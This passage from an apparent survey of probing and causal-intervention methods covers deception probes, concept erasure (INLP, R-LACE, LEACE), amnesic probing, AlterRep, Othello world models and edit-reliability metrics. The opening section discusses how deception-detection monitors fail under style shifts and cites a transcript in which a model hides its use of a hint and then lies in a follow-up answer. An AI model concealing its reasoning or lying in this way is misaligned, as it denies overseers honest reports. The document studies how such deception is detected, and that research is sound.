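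Much of Sachin Kumar's most striking result seems to depend on the choice of layer. When the largest model answered in styles such as pirate talk or poetry, the average AUROC of a probe on layer 27 fell to 0.485, which the paper calls complete collapse. In a later experiment, a probe on layer 34 averaged about 0.92 over the same eight styles without any special training. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the AUROC on the other four from 0.921 to 0.983. The better probe may have learned to recognise deception, or it may have learned to recognise the instruction in more varied text.

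Researchers have tried to restrict probes to the parts of the hidden state that carry over to new settings. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes splitting Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states into their main directions of variation and choosing some of them for the probe. Rankings calculated from the training data failed to identify the right set, and so did rankings calculated from the new data. A language model that looked at what each direction seemed to represent could pick out ones likely to transfer. This fits Eisenstein's argument that statistics alone can't identify the harmful correlations.

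A more direct approach is to match the honest and deceptive examples on everything except honesty. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gives a pair of transcripts from Qwen3.5-397B, a model that reasons before it answers. In both, the prompt contains a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model mentions the answer key in its private reasoning but not in its visible answer. In the honest transcript, the hint points to C, the correct answer, which the model also chooses without a hint. In the deceptive one, the hint points to D and the model argues for D. The model answers "Yes" to a follow-up question in both transcripts, which is true in the first and a lie in the second.

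The probe scored the deceptive transcript above all 197 honest ones for that model and the honest transcript below all 197 deceptive ones. Neither the presence of a hint nor the word "Yes" can explain the difference. But this is only one pair, and only one of its answers is correct, so a probe that detected wrong answers could rank them the same way.

### Models trained on text with a known origin

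A control task with random labels removes the structure of the real task, and a matched pair rules out only the cues that someone thought to match. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) found a closer comparison by studying a model whose training text came from a process they knew exactly. They ask whether a language model has learned the latent variables behind its training text, which shaped the text but don't appear in it.

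Their experiment extends *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023). A language model with 350 million parameters (adjustable weights) learned to predict the next token in texts that each describe a short program for moving a robot around a two-dimensional grid. Each text begins with several pairs of grids, showing the world before and after the program runs, and then gives the program as a list of actions.

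The text leaves out the states in between. If $S_0$ is the starting state, $A_i$ the $i$-th action and $S_i$ the state after it, the process is a structural causal model with the equation

$$S_i = f(S_{i-1}, A_i)$$

where $f$ contains the rules for what each action does. A model could in principle predict programs fairly well from patterns in the words, without keeping track of the robot. In the 2023 study, a probe recovered the intermediate states from the hidden states more and more accurately as the model's training went on, which suggested that the model had learned to follow the program.

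But the probe could have worked out some of the robot's states itself. A language model's hidden states normally contain a record of the words it has just read. A probe trained on thousands of programs labelled with their intermediate states might learn what each action does, and then calculate the state from the record of actions. Its accuracy would then be high even if the model had learned nothing about the robot.

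### The effect that runs through the model

Jin and Rinard treat this as a mediation problem. The meanings of the actions affect the probe's accuracy by two routes. They shaped the text the language model was trained on, and they determine the labels the probe is trained on. Only the first route runs through the language model, so the investigator wants to measure that indirect effect and exclude the direct one.

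Ideally, she would change the first route and leave the second alone. She would train another language model on text in which the actions mean something else, then train a probe on its hidden states to recover the original states. Let $A(m, s)$ be the accuracy of a probe for states calculated with meanings $s$, applied to a model trained on text with meanings $m$. With $o$ for the original meanings and $b$ for the changed ones, the indirect effect is

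$$A(o, o) - A(b, o)$$

The second model was never trained on text in which the actions have their original meanings. Any accuracy the probe reaches on this model must come from the probe's own training or from information that any such model would provide, such as a record of the words.

The comparison is fair only if the changed meanings are as hard to learn as the original ones. Jin and Rinard's valid baseline therefore keeps the same set of actions but permutes which word stands for which action. Suppose "move" and "turn left" trade meanings. Under the original meanings, the program "turn left, move, move" turns the robot left and moves it two squares forward. Under the permuted ones, it moves the robot one square forward and turns it left twice. If a probe has only a record of the words, the two sets of meanings are about equally hard for it to learn.

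In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a word has the same random label wherever it occurs, so the probe can ignore the context. Here, by contrast, the state after each action depends on all the earlier actions under both sets of meanings.

Training a second language model just to get a baseline is expensive. Jin and Rinard prove a proposition that makes it unnecessary under their conditions: the investigator can keep the original model and train a second probe on it to recover the states under the permuted meanings. The quantity to calculate is then

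$$A(o, o) - A(o, b)$$

The reason is easiest to see when two actions simply trade meanings. If programs use both actions equally often, the text for the second model would be the original text with the two words exchanged throughout, so the second model would learn what the first one learned, with those words exchanged. Probing the second model for the original states then amounts to probing the first for the permuted states. Both probes can use the same hidden states, and only their labels differ.

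### States the text shows and states it never shows

Each program has six to ten actions, so the final grid in a text can show the state after any action from the sixth to the tenth. Jin and Rinard call these later states bound. The state after the sixth action is bound although the text of a ten-action program hides it, because the text of a six-action program shows it. The states after each of the first five actions are free, because no training text shows them. The model could learn about free states only indirectly, because later states depend on them.

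The table gives Jin and Rinard's two sets of results in approximate percentages. The baseline figures are simply the first column minus the last.

| Hidden states of the grid world | Probe's accuracy | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 52 and 58 | 48 and 51 | 4 and 7 |
| Bound | 48 and 51 | 36 and 36 | 12 and 15 |

The model seems to represent the free states better when judged by raw accuracy, but the bound states better once the baseline is subtracted. Probing for a set of meanings that the model never encountered gives roughly nine-tenths of the accuracy for free states, compared with about three-quarters or less for bound states. This is probably because the free states come early in the program. A probe can compute much of the state itself after only two or three actions, but after eight it relies more on the model's representations.

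The result also fits the model's training. Predicting a program from its starting and final grids rewards a model for representing how programs lead to final states, and for representing earlier states only as far as this helps with the prediction. The remaining difference of 4 to 7 points for free states is small, but it is some evidence that the model learned about variables that never appeared in its training text.

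The size of the difference depends on the baseline, and one alternative baseline gave values near zero. Such a value doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned nothing, because some permutations preserve too much of the original structure. Suppose the robot always starts facing north and the baseline swaps only left and right. On a grid without obstacles, the robot's path under the new meanings is the mirror image of its original path. If the model tracked the original path perfectly, a probe could find the mirror image just as easily, and the difference would be zero.

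A milder version of this problem could affect any baseline. The difference understates what the model has learned whenever knowing the original states helps the second probe, and overstates it if the permuted meanings are harder to compute than the original ones. The proposition makes the comparison easy, but the investigator still has to argue that the baseline is fair.

### Properties of ordinary text

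Latent causal probing requires knowing the process that generated the text, and nobody knows that process for the books and web pages that most language models learn from. It also requires an equally plausible alternative process. Actions in a grid world have only the meanings someone assigns them, so permuting those meanings gives an equally good world. Part of speech has no such natural alternative. One can label "dog" as a verb, but the label makes no sense for English text in which "dog" behaves like a noun, and if "dog" really were a verb, the text would contain different sentences.

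Other researchers do not seem to have taken up the method or published criticism of it since 2024. Jin's doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (2024), examines more broadly how far models trained only on text can come to understand it. The grid-world results show that a model can learn some hidden structure from text alone, but they don't show how much a far larger model has learned about grammar, harm or deception from ordinary text, which has a less regular structure and is much more varied.

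The reversal in the grid-world results matters for ordinary probing studies, which often compare raw accuracies. Suppose a probe detects the grammatical number of a subject with 95% accuracy and the truth of a statement with 80%. The probe might do better on grammatical number simply because that property is easier to work out from the words. Comparing two layers or two models on the same property is somewhat safer, but Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo show that this can also mislead, because layers differ in how easily a probe can identify the words.

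For ordinary text, an investigator can still build a partial baseline for each shortcut she suspects the probe of using. To test for reliance on token position, she can shuffle labels among tokens at the same position. To test for reliance on the style of a request, she can try harmless requests in the same style, as Wang and colleagues did. Each comparison can rule out one explanation, but the probe may still depend on something nobody has considered. For a safety monitor, a correlate that is reliable in every setting where the monitor will be used may be good enough. A claim about what the model has learned needs stronger evidence, because a probe that reads a correlate gives the same answers as one that reads the property wherever the correlate and the property agree.

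## Removing or changing a property inside a model

Causal probing tests whether a model uses the information that a probe can detect in it. For example, given "The boy with the keys ___ the door", an investigator edits the part of BERT's hidden state at the gap that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, runs the remaining layers, and compares the prediction with the one BERT makes without the edit.

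Canby and colleagues write such edits with Pearl's do-operator. If $Z$ is the subject's number, the counterfactual intervention $do(Z = \text{plural})$ makes the hidden state encode a plural subject, while concept removal, $do(Z = 0)$, makes it encode neither number. The test compares the model's ordinary predictions for a sentence $x$, $P_M(\cdot \mid x)$, with its predictions after the edit, $P_M(\cdot \mid x, do(Z))$. If BERT uses the subject's number, the counterfactual intervention should change its predicted verb from "locks" to "lock". After removal, we can expect only that BERT will choose the right verb less often.

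### An example with two numbers

A hidden state with two numbers is enough to show how the edits work, although real ones contain hundreds or thousands. Let the hidden state be $h = (2, 1)$ and the probe's direction be $w = (1, 0)$. The probe's score is $w \cdot h = 2$, and a positive score means the subject is singular.

Removal subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $w$, which leaves $(0, 1)$ and a score of zero. Reversal changes the sign of that part, which gives $(-2, 1)$, so the probe predicts "plural" as confidently as it predicted "singular" before. Suppose the model also encodes a second property along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$.

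| Edit | Hidden state | First property | Second property |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2.0 |
| Removal | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Reversal | (−2, 1) | −2 | −0.4 |

Both edits change the second property's score, and reversal changes its sign. Each unit of change along $w$ moves the second score by 0.6, because the two directions overlap. If the model's output depended only on the second property, reversal could still change the output, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the model used the first property.

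### Iterative nullspace projection

A real hidden state usually has many directions that help to predict a property, so removing one probe's direction isn't enough. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed repeating the step. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe with weights $w$ and applies

$$h' = \left(I - \frac{w w^\top}{w^\top w}\right) h$$

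to every hidden state. The matrix in brackets is a projection onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors to which the probe gives a score of zero. The method then trains a new probe on the edited states, removes its direction too, and continues until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common answer. If the property has more than two values, the probe has a direction for each value and a round removes all of them.

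Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GloVe, an older collection that gives each word a single fixed vector. They wanted to remove the difference between words with male associations and words with female ones. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first and with 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. After ten rounds with directions learned from data, a linear classifier scored 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after they removed ten directions defined by pairs such as "he" and "she".

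A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the edited vectors with 85.0% accuracy. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, which is enough if the next step is linear, like the last layer of many classifiers. If an edited vector goes back into the middle of a language model, the remaining nonlinear layers may be able to use the information that is left.

Removing a property across a whole dataset also does not guarantee its removal within each group. In biographies labelled by profession, for example, a classifier may be unable to detect gender overall but still detect it among the nurses. For such data, the researchers trained the probe in each round on biographies from one randomly chosen profession.

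### R-LACE

Removing many directions destroys other information. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) shows that nullspace projection can remove more directions than necessary, because the direction that best predicts a property isn't always the best one to delete.

In the two-number example, suppose that, across many sentences, both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and that singular and plural subjects differ on average only in the first number. A least-squares probe then points along $(1, -0.5)$, because subtracting half of the second number cancels some of the variation the two share. Deleting that direction leaves $(0.5, 1)$, which still contains part of the first number and so still helps predict whether the subject is singular or plural. A second round deletes that direction too and leaves nothing of the hidden state, although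 deleting only $(1, 0)$ at the start would have been enough.

To find a better direction, Ravfogel and colleagues treat removal as a game between a predictor with weights $\theta$ and an opponent who chooses a projection $P$:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k} \sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\, \theta^\top P x_n\big)$$

Here $x_n$ is a hidden state, $y_n$ is the value of the property, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\mathcal{P}_k$ is the set of projections that delete $k$ directions. The predictor minimizes the loss, and the opponent maximizes it.

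If the predictor is a linear regression, the game has an exact solution, which removes the covariance between the hidden states and the property. For classification, the researchers found no exact solution. Their method, R-LACE, makes the problem easier by allowing blends of projections during the search, and it alternates between improving the predictor and improving the projection. R-LACE fixes the number of deleted directions in advance, but it doesn't guarantee that a classifier will fail to predict the property afterwards, so this has to be checked.

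The check went well on BERT's vectors for the biographies. The table shows how accurately linear classifiers predicted gender, which the researchers wanted to remove, and profession, which they wanted to keep. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Directions deleted | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| Nullspace projection | 1 | 99.0 | 79.1 |
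| Nullspace projection | 100 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8 | 77.3 |

The researchers first compressed each vector to 300 dimensions. R-LACE then had to remove one direction, while nullspace projection had to remove about a hundred. But on GloVe vectors, nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender with over 90% accuracy after R-LACE.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) describes a simpler method, which deletes the direction that joins the average vectors of the two groups. On the gender data, this single step hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

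### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) proves that an edit prevents linear predictors trained with any convex loss from predicting a property better than the best constant guess if and only if it makes the average hidden state the same for every value of the property. These predictors include standard logistic regression and linear support vector machines.

Many linear edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by the average squared change. For a property with two values, its formula reduces to

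$$h' = h - \delta\, \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two averages, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The edit moves each state along $\delta$. How far it moves depends on how much of the state's position along $\delta$ the other directions fail to predict.

In the example with a correlation of 0.5 and an overall average of zero, LEACE turns $(2, 1)$ into $(0.5, 1)$, whereas deleting the first number gives $(0, 1)$. LEACE keeps 0.5 in the first position because the second number, which is unrelated to the property, predicts that value. The average squared change is 0.75, compared with 1 for deletion. The second property's score falls from 2.0 to 1.1 with LEACE and to 0.8 with deletion, so LEACE still does some damage, but less.

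The theorem is narrower than the paper's claim that LEACE prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a property. Suppose that, along one direction, singular subjects have the values −1 and 1 equally often, and plural subjects have −3 and 3 equally often. The averages are equal, so LEACE changes nothing and logistic regression learns nothing. But a linear rule that labels every value above 2 as plural is right 75% of the time. A rule based on distance from zero is always right, and a nonlinear layer could easily compute that distance.

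Later methods try to remove such information too. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear probe with a neural network and uses the network's gradients to determine how to move each vector. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) starts with a version of LEACE, then searches for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages. The number of directions it keeps sets the balance between removing the property and preserving everything else. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) extends the game behind R-LACE so that one edit can account for several properties and the relations between them.

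### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used nullspace projection to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They removed one property at a time from BERT's last hidden state and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

Deleting hundreds of directions could harm the predictions regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows their results when BERT's input included every word in the sentence, even the one it had to predict. Before any deletion, its accuracy was about 94%. The last two columns give its accuracy after each kind of deletion.

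| Property | Probe's accuracy | Most common answer | Directions deleted | After random deletion | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
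| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The random-deletion control matters most for grammatical relations. Removing them lowered BERT's accuracy by 87 percentage points, but random deletion lowered it by nearly as much, so the result is little evidence of whether BERT uses them. Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random deletion.

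Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the loss from removing the property (a rank correlation of about 0.09 in absolute value). They used the total loss, which depends heavily on how many directions the method deleted. Subtracting the loss from deleting random directions gives a rank correlation of about 0.6 from the same table. With only six properties, neither figure is precise enough to show how closely probe accuracy tracks a model's use of a property in general.

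Phrase boundaries are better evidence that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model uses a property where the probe finds it. A probe detected where phrases start with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from always giving the most common answer, yet removing this information didn't hurt BERT's predictions at all. The researchers suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer needed them in the last one.

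They repeated the test with the target word hidden, as it is during most of BERT's training. BERT was right 57% of the time. Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered this to 33%, compared with 55% for random deletion. Removing phrase boundaries lowered it by less than 2 points. For grammatical relations, the procedure deleted 820 directions from a vector of only 768 numbers. This left nothing useful, and random deletion gave the same accuracy, 4.7%.

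BERT's mistakes also fit the idea that it had lost information about parts of speech. Its accuracy on hidden determiners, such as "the" and "a", fell from 82% to 17%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200. In one sentence, it replaced "and" with "rotate". Random damage would be less likely to produce this pattern.

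A second control tested whether the edit had removed more than the intended property. The researchers gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy on visible words rose to 97% for the 12 parts of speech, above its original level, but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so that edit had removed other information as well. Recovering the original accuracy is a slightly lenient standard, because adding the labels and retraining also improved the unedited model by 3 to 4 points.

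Removing a property from an earlier layer often didn't last. With all words visible, removing part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had apparently made the information linear again, perhaps from nonlinear traces left after the removal. *LEACE* includes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer in turn, so later layers have less opportunity to restore it.

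### Changing where a clause ends

Removal takes away information that the model may always have had, so the remaining layers receive an unusual input. AlterRep instead gives the property a definite value. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, built it on the directions that nullspace projection finds. If each direction $w$ has length 1 and $h_N$ is what remains of the hidden state without them, the two edited versions are

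$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_w |w \cdot h|\, w, \qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha \sum_w |w \cdot h|\, w$$

Every probe then gives $h^+$ a positive score and $h^-$ a negative one, whatever the original scores were. With one direction and $\alpha = 1$, $h^-$ is the same as the reversal in the two-number example. The researchers used eight directions and $\alpha = 4$, which pushes the state much further. In the example, $\alpha = 4$ would give $(-8, 1)$ and lower the second property's score to −4.0.

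AlterRep has been used to test whether BERT keeps track of relative clauses, such as "the officers love" in "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The gap is outside the clause, so the correct verb is "is", which agrees with "skater". If BERT treated the gap as inside the clause, it should predict "are", to agree with "officers". Editing BERT's representation of whether the gap is inside the clause should therefore change the verb it predicts, without altering the number of either noun.

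The probes' training sentences made this more plausible. All the verbs were in the past tense, where "liked" is the same for singular and plural subjects, so the probes were less likely to pick up grammatical number. The sentences also included pairs such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". "Book" is inside a relative clause in the first and outside one in the second, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the word.

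To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities of "is" and "are":

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{P(\text{wrong verb})}{P(\text{wrong verb}) + P(\text{right verb})}$$

When the nouns differed in number, BERT assigned the wrong verb an average probability of 8% before the edit. Making the hidden state encode "inside the clause" raised this probability by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect in layer 7 of 12. Encoding "outside the clause" lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error. BERT already preferred the right verb in 95% of cases, so there was little room for improvement. Among the sentences it had originally got wrong, the same edit lowered the wrong verb's probability by up to 16 points.

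Several comparisons support the interpretation. When both nouns had the same number, or when the sentence had no relative clause, the edits made no significant difference. If the edits had simply damaged the hidden state or changed the subject's number, errors should have risen there too. Edits along random directions sometimes had very small effects, but these didn't follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent the types in partly the same way.

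Probes could detect relative clauses accurately at every layer, but the edits had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8. This is clearer evidence than the correlation from amnesic probing that a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use. The researchers warn against reading too much into the layers without an effect, because their edits were linear and later layers might respond to the property in a way that a linear edit misses. The results were less clear for smaller versions of BERT, and in the smallest, which has two layers, the edits had no more effect than random ones.

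Millière (2024) argues in *Language Models as Models of Language* that interventions on models trained under controlled conditions could also help test hypotheses about how people acquire language.

### Edits that follow a probe's gradient

A linear edit has a fixed set of directions. If the probe is a neural network, the best direction can differ from one hidden state to the next, and its gradient shows which small changes would alter its prediction fastest. Canby and colleagues describe interventions that search for a nearby hidden state to which the probe $g$ assigns the new value $z'$:

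$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h'} \mathcal{L}\big(g(h'), z'\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |h'_i - h_i| \le \epsilon$$

The constraint keeps each number in the hidden state within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The search methods come from research on adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input chosen to make a classifier fail. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, changes every number by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the loss.

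Such an edit can be imprecise even when $\epsilon$ is small. Suppose the probe's direction in the two-number example is $(1, 0.1)$, so that the second number hardly affects the score, and $\epsilon$ is 3. The fast gradient sign method lowers both numbers by 3 and gives $(-1, -2)$, with a probe score of −1.2. Moving straight along the probe's direction would give the same score at about $(-1.27, 0.67)$, with much less change to the second number. Other attacks take several smaller steps and can change direction between them, but all of them are designed to change the probe's answer, and they may do so by exploiting a quirk of the probe that the language model doesn't share.

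### Copying a state from another input

An interchange intervention needs no probe. The investigator runs two sentences through BERT, such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door" and "The boys with the keys ___ the door". She copies the hidden state at the gap from the second run into the first and lets the first run finish. If BERT now predicts "lock" instead of "locks", the copied state must carry information that changes the verb.

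The advantage of copying a whole hidden state from one sentence to another is that the model itself produced the new state. But this copies everything in the state, so the researcher needs pairs of sentences that differ only in the property of interest. Canby and colleagues point out that training a probe doesn't require such pairs. Copying the whole state also shows only that the information is somewhere in the vector at that layer.

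Distributed alignment search looks for the part of the vector that matters. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The investigator first states a causal hypothesis, for instance that the subject's number determines the verb's number. The method then learns a rotation $R$ of the hidden state. After the rotation, it copies the first $k$ numbers from the source sentence's state $h_s$ into the base sentence's state $h_b$ and rotates the result back:

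$$h' = R^\top\big[(I - \Pi)\,R h_b + \Pi\,R h_s\big]$$

where $\Pi$ keeps the first $k$ numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $R$, but not the language model, until the output matches what the hypothesis predicts. If the base is "The boy with the keys" and the source is "The girls with the hat", the target is a plural verb, whatever the other nouns are. The sentences can therefore differ in many ways, as long as the investigator knows the right output under her hypothesis.

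Copying only part of a state can produce a state unlike that of either input. In the two-number example, let the source state be $(-1, 3)$. The second property scores 2.0 in the base and 1.8 in the source. Copying the whole source state would give a score of 1.8, but copying only the part along $(1, 0)$ gives $(-1, 1)$, which scores 0.2.

Distributed alignment search chooses directions by their effect on the model's output rather than by how well they predict the property, as a probe does, so it avoids directions the model doesn't use. But success on the training pairs is partly a result of the search. The investigator therefore needs to test the learned rotation on new pairs, preferably with different words and sentence structures.

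### The Othello experiments

Edits can be easier to judge in a game, where the rules determine exactly what should follow from a change. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board and capture each other's discs by trapping a line of them between two of their own. A move is legal only if it captures at least one disc, so the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs already on the board.

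Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from randomly generated games. The training data included neither the rules nor the board, but the model learned to predict legal moves almost without error. A probe with one hidden layer classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's hidden states with an error rate of about 2%, compared with about 20% for linear probes.

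The researchers then followed the probe's gradient to edit the hidden state until the probe detected the opposite colour on one square. They repeated the edit in the later layers because those layers also receive information from parts of the game the edit hadn't touched. If the model used its representation of the board, its predictions should have switched to moves that were legal on the edited board.

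The model's predictions had an average of about 2.7 errors before the edit and about 0.1 after it, both measured against the legal moves on the edited board. Errors included illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce. The model couldn't have memorised the moves for such boards from its training games, so this is strong evidence that it computed them from something like a board.

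*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later explained why the linear probes had performed poorly. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a single linear direction for "black" can't work on both. With the labels changed to "mine" and "yours", linear probes were highly accurate. Simply adding a probe's direction to the hidden state changed the predicted moves about as reliably as the gradient edits had.

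### Changed and unchanged outputs

If an edit changes the output, the later layers must depend on something the edit altered, but not necessarily on the property the investigator had in mind. The random control in amnesic probing rules out general damage from deleting that many directions, but it is a weak test for correlated properties. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by about 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the two properties in the example. A probe trained on correlated data could pick a direction that overlaps heavily with a second property, so that deleting it partly removes that property too. Random edits would seldom do this.

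Confirming a specific prediction is more convincing than showing a drop in accuracy. In the relative-clause experiment, the edit had to favour the noun inside the clause and make no difference when the nouns agreed. In the Othello experiment, it had to produce a particular set of legal moves. An unrelated side effect is unlikely to match such predictions across many cases. But a large edit may create hidden states that never occur in ordinary use, so the size of its effect isn't a reliable measure of the property's usual influence.

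An unchanged output is harder to interpret. The edit may have left a nonlinear trace that later layers can use, or the investigator may have described the property differently from how the model represents it. For example, someone who tried only linear edits for "black" and "white" might have concluded that the Othello model didn't use a board. The model may also have used the property in a layer before the edit, as Elazar and colleagues suggest for phrase boundaries.

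A model can also contain the same information twice. Suppose it chooses a plural verb if either of two hidden states indicates a plural subject, and both do. Removing the information from one state doesn't change the verb, although the model uses both. When an investigator disables one part of a network, other parts can also contribute more than before, which researchers call the Hydra effect. *Causal Interventions*, a page of research notes, recommends disabling the suspected backup together with the original part. If the output changes only when both are disabled, the first test had no effect because of the backup, rather than because the model ignored the property.

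## How far interventions on representations can be trusted

Researchers can interpret a changed or unchanged output only if they know what their edit did to the hidden state. Canby and colleagues proposed a way to measure how fully an edit changes the target property and how much else it disturbs, and used it to compare six methods for removing or changing properties.

### Scoring an edit

Their measurements rely on validation probes, which are not used to make the edits. One predicts the subject's number from the hidden state, and another predicts the number of the noun just before the gap, such as "keys" in "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The researchers trained these probes on different sentences from those used to train the probe that guides the edits, so they are less likely to share its quirks.

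Completeness compares the validation probe's probabilities after the edit, $\hat P_Z$, with those a perfect edit would give, $P_Z^*$. The measure of difference is the total variation distance $\delta$, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For a property with $k$ possible values,

$$c_{\text{counterfactual}} = 1 - \delta(\hat P_Z, P_Z^*), \qquad c_{\text{removal}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P_Z, P_Z^*)$$

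A perfect counterfactual intervention makes the probe certain of the new value, while a perfect removal makes it assign equal probability to all $k$ values. For removals, the factor $k/(k-1)$ makes the score run from 0 to 1. If an edit meant to encode "plural" leaves the validation probe 90% sure of "plural", its completeness is 0.9. If a removal leaves the probe 80% sure of "singular", the distance from an even split is 0.3 and the completeness is 0.4.

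The even split makes sense even though about 70% of the subjects in the test sentences are singular. A new classifier trained on the edited states would learn to guess "singular", but BERT can't learn to do this because its weights stay fixed, and Canby and colleagues don't let the validation probes learn it either. Earlier critics of removal had mostly asked whether a model could recover the property after further training, not whether the existing model still uses it.

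Selectivity compares a validation probe's probabilities for another property before and after the edit:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_{\text{after}}, \hat P_{\text{before}})}{m}$$

where $m$ is the largest distance any edit could have caused, 1 minus the smallest of the original probabilities. If the probe was 90% sure that "keys" was plural and is 60% sure afterwards, the distance is 0.3, $m$ is 0.9 and the selectivity is 0.67. With $C$ and $S$ for the averages over all test sentences, reliability is their harmonic mean:

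$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low whenever either score is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but if the probe was 97% sure of "singular", the edit's completeness as a counterfactual intervention is 0.03 and its reliability is about 0.06.

### Removal and counterfactual edits compared

The test sentences came from a collection of more than a million Wikipedia sentences. Only about 50,000 of the 305,000 in the test set had a noun in a prepositional phrase just before the verb, so only these could show whether an edit had disturbed that noun's grammatical number. The noun's number was correlated with the subject's. A little under half of the subjects were plural when the noun was plural, compared with about a quarter when it was singular. Since a probe trained on such data might rely partly on the wrong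 noun, the researchers trained the validation probes on a subset in which the two numbers were independent. In the final layer, these probes correctly identified the subject's number 97.3% of the time and the other noun's number 94.4% of the time.

The table gives reliability in the final layer of BERT, GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, a family of models built for research. Every method has a setting for the strength of its edits, such as how many directions it deletes, and each score is for the setting that gave the highest reliability. The last three methods follow the gradient of a neural probe. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

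| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection (removal) | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| R-LACE (removal) | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep (linear counterfactual) | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
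| AutoAttack | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

On BERT, every counterfactual method beat both removal methods. An earlier draft of the paper, which tested only BERT, gave separate scores for completeness, selectivity and reliability. AlterRep scored 1.00, 0.72 and 0.83, while nullspace projection scored 0.33, 0.78 and 0.46. Nullspace projection disturbed the other noun slightly less but was far from removing the subject's grammatical number. The draft concluded that removal is much less reliable than counterfactual intervention, and that nonlinear methods are better in early and middle layers and linear ones in later layers.

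In the version published in December 2025, Canby and colleagues drop the second conclusion and find nonlinear interventions "almost always more reliable than linear interventions". The exception is BERT's last three layers, where AlterRep did best, and the draft had in effect generalised from them. The case against removal is also weaker now. Nullspace projection scored higher than AlterRep on all three Pythia models, although AlterRep uses the directions that nullspace projection finds. On those models, the gradient methods have an advantage over removal, but counterfactual edits in general do not.

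### Why removal scores badly

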